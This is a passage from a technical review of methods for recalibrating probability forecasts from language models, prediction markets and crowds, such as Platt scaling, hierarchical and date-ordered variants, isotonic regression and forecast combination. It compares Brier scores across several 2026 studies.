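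The objection holds for a single question but not for the group. In the example, the total squared error still falls, from 0.040 to 0.025. The earlier proof that projection never raises the quadratic loss applies here too, because the outcomes always obey the logical constraints. In the experiment, projection improved the score on the original questions by 2.8%, to 0.1474. Asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile the numbers itself also removed the contradictions but made the score 4% worse.

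Yuan and colleagues got the best results by training a small language model instead of fitting a recalibration map. The model read the forecasts for a whole group of related questions, together with the reasoning behind each one, and revised them. Training penalised inaccuracy, contradictions and large departures from the original forecasts. The score fell to 0.1375, and the discrepancy between forecasts for questions and their negations fell by 89%. Without the reasoning, the score was 0.1476, about the same as with projection. The written reasoning contains information that the stated probability lacks, so a method that uses it can lower the refinement term as well as the calibration term. However, the method's improvement in accuracy over a plain average of ten runs was small enough to be due to chance.

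### Untrained and trained forecasters

The largest gains from recalibration come from a study of scientific evidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 16 results from published biology experiments and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. The hypotheses had already been tested, so the models were forecasting only in the sense that they had not seen the outcomes. Half of the hypotheses in each of three fields were true.

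The researchers, most of them at the company Edison Scientific, also trained an open model, Qwen3, using proper scoring rules. They call the three trained versions Ibis0. Two state a probability in words, one after writing out its reasoning, and the third is a classifier with a numerical output. For every model, the researchers split each field's 2,000 test cases in half, fitted Platt scaling to one half and scored it on the other.

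| Model | Brier score before | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| *Not trained for the task* | | |
| Qwen3, direct answer | 0.334 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.288 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| *Trained for the task* | | |
| Ibis0, direct answer | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.171 |

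Before Platt scaling, all four untrained models did worse than a constant forecast of 0.5, which has a Brier score of 0.25. Their forecasts ranked the hypotheses by likelihood fairly well, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated. Training had already improved the calibration of the Ibis0 models, so Platt scaling helped them little. After both had been recalibrated, the Ibis0 classifier still beat Claude Opus 5 by 0.03 because it was better at telling true hypotheses from false ones.

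Igoe and colleagues describe the untrained models as underconfident, meaning that hypotheses turned out to be true more often than the models' probabilities implied, not that the forecasts were too close to 0.5. If a model gives 0.3 to a group of hypotheses of which half are true, its forecasts need a positive intercept to raise them, which the fitted Platt scaling could provide. Extremising by the fixed factor √3 would instead lower the 0.3 to 0.19.

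The right correction also varied by field. Platt scaling improved Claude Opus 5's score by 0.114 on both the effects of drugs on gene activity and the genes that cancer cells depend on, but by only 0.005 on links between genetic variants and traits. A map fitted to the first two fields would probably have worsened forecasts in the third.

When Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two fields of biology and tested it on the third, it kept between 58% and 86% of the improvement in calibration but essentially none of the improvement in resolution. It had learned roughly how confident to be in an unfamiliar field, but not which hypotheses were more likely to be true.

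### A separate correction for each source

One could fit a separate map for every source of questions, but a source with ten known outcomes can't support one. *Hierarchical Platt scaling* is a compromise. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, uses the formula

logit(corrected forecast) = a × logit(p) + b + δ_s,

where all sources share a and b, and δ_s is an extra intercept for source s. The fit minimises log loss plus a penalty of λ Σ δ_s², with λ = 1, so a source gets a large adjustment only if its record demands one.

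Suppose a source's forecasts are all 0.5, the shared map leaves them unchanged, and 70% of the events happen. Without the penalty, the corrected forecast is 0.70 no matter how few outcomes have been recorded. With the penalty, and the log loss summed over forecasts, the corrected forecast is 0.61 after ten outcomes and 0.68 after a hundred. Every source has the same slope, so the method can correct a source whose forecasts are too high overall, but not one that is unusually overconfident near both 0 and 1.

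Murphy tested the method on a search agent that keeps a running summary of its evidence, using 400 ForecastBench questions from nine sources. When the agent ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, neither ordinary nor hierarchical Platt scaling produced a gain distinguishable from chance.

Preliminary runs with another model, Kimi K2.5, did show gains. Murphy measures these gains with the *Brier index*, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. Near an index of 70, one point corresponds to a difference of about 0.006 in Brier score.

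| Forecasts from Kimi K2.5 | Ordinary Platt scaling | Hierarchical Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Model sees the market or crowd forecast | +0.72 | +0.98 |
| Model does not see it | +1.48 | +1.80 |

Most of the gain came from the shared constants, and the source intercepts added about 0.3 points. Recalibration helped less when the model was given a crowd's forecast, presumably because that forecast was a good reference point for the scale.

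Even the weak result for Gemini is slightly too favorable because of how Murphy fitted the maps in the main comparison. He left out one forecast at a time, but ForecastBench asks some questions for several dates. The map for "Will this price be higher in 30 days?" could therefore be fitted using the outcome of the same question at 7 days.

Replaying old questions can also distort recalibration, because a search engine may return an article written after the event. Leaked answers justify more confidence than is warranted in live forecasts, so a map fitted to such a record would make live forecasts too extreme. Leaks seem to be rare. Murphy's audit flagged 1.5% of the agent's search results, and Alur and colleagues estimate 1.65% for theirs. When they replaced the forecast with 0.5 on every question that had raised repeated warnings, the Brier score changed by less than 0.001.

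### Isotonic regression and Platt scaling in date order

A stricter test uses only the outcomes known on the day of each forecast. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) replayed 4,974 questions from nine sources this way in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* The forecasts they recalibrated for this comparison came from prediction markets, forecasting crowds and statistical models, not from language models. Isotonic regression scored 0.07556 and Platt scaling 0.07573.

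A difference of 0.00017 is far too small to be reliable with 4,974 questions, so it is best treated as a tie. Isotonic regression still did better here than on the AIA Forecaster's 498 questions, where it clearly trailed, because its extra variance matters much less with ten times as many outcomes.

Their Platt scaling also adapts to each source. It fits both constants twice, once to all the known outcomes and once to those from the source, then takes a weighted average of the two fits. This lets the slope differ between sources, unlike in Murphy's version. The source's own fit gets a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is the number of known outcomes from that source, so the two fits count equally at 50 outcomes. The method leaves every forecast unchanged until 150 outcomes are known in total.

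Tiwari and colleagues then asked whether language models could improve these recalibrated forecasts. Four open models answered the same questions without searching the web or seeing the existing forecast. The best of them scored 0.0946, about 25% worse than the forecasts already available. A less accurate forecast can still help, if its disagreements tend to point towards the outcome. Write g for the existing forecast, f for the model's and y for the outcome, and move g a fraction w of the way towards f. The average loss changes by

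2w × mean of (f − g)(g − y) + w² × mean of (f − g)².

The first average is negative when the model's forecast f tends to be below g where g is too high and above g where g is too low. Some positive w then lowers the loss, even if f is a poor forecast on its own.

Combining all four models' forecasts with the existing ones, using weights learned from earlier outcomes and a final isotonic correction, brought the score to 0.0732. The correction accounted for about 0.0007 of the improvement. The gain was largest, at about 0.008, on questions about economic data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. It was between 0.003 and 0.005 for crowds and the play-money market Manifold, and too small to distinguish from zero for the real-money market Polymarket. Giving the models the existing forecast beforehand made their own forecasts more accurate but roughly halved the improvement from combining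 the two, because the models' forecasts stayed closer to the existing one.

Alur and colleagues found a similar pattern on 1,610 questions from a busy prediction market. Even after its final correction, their system scored 0.126, compared with 0.111 for the market price. A mixture of about one third system and two thirds market price scored 0.106.
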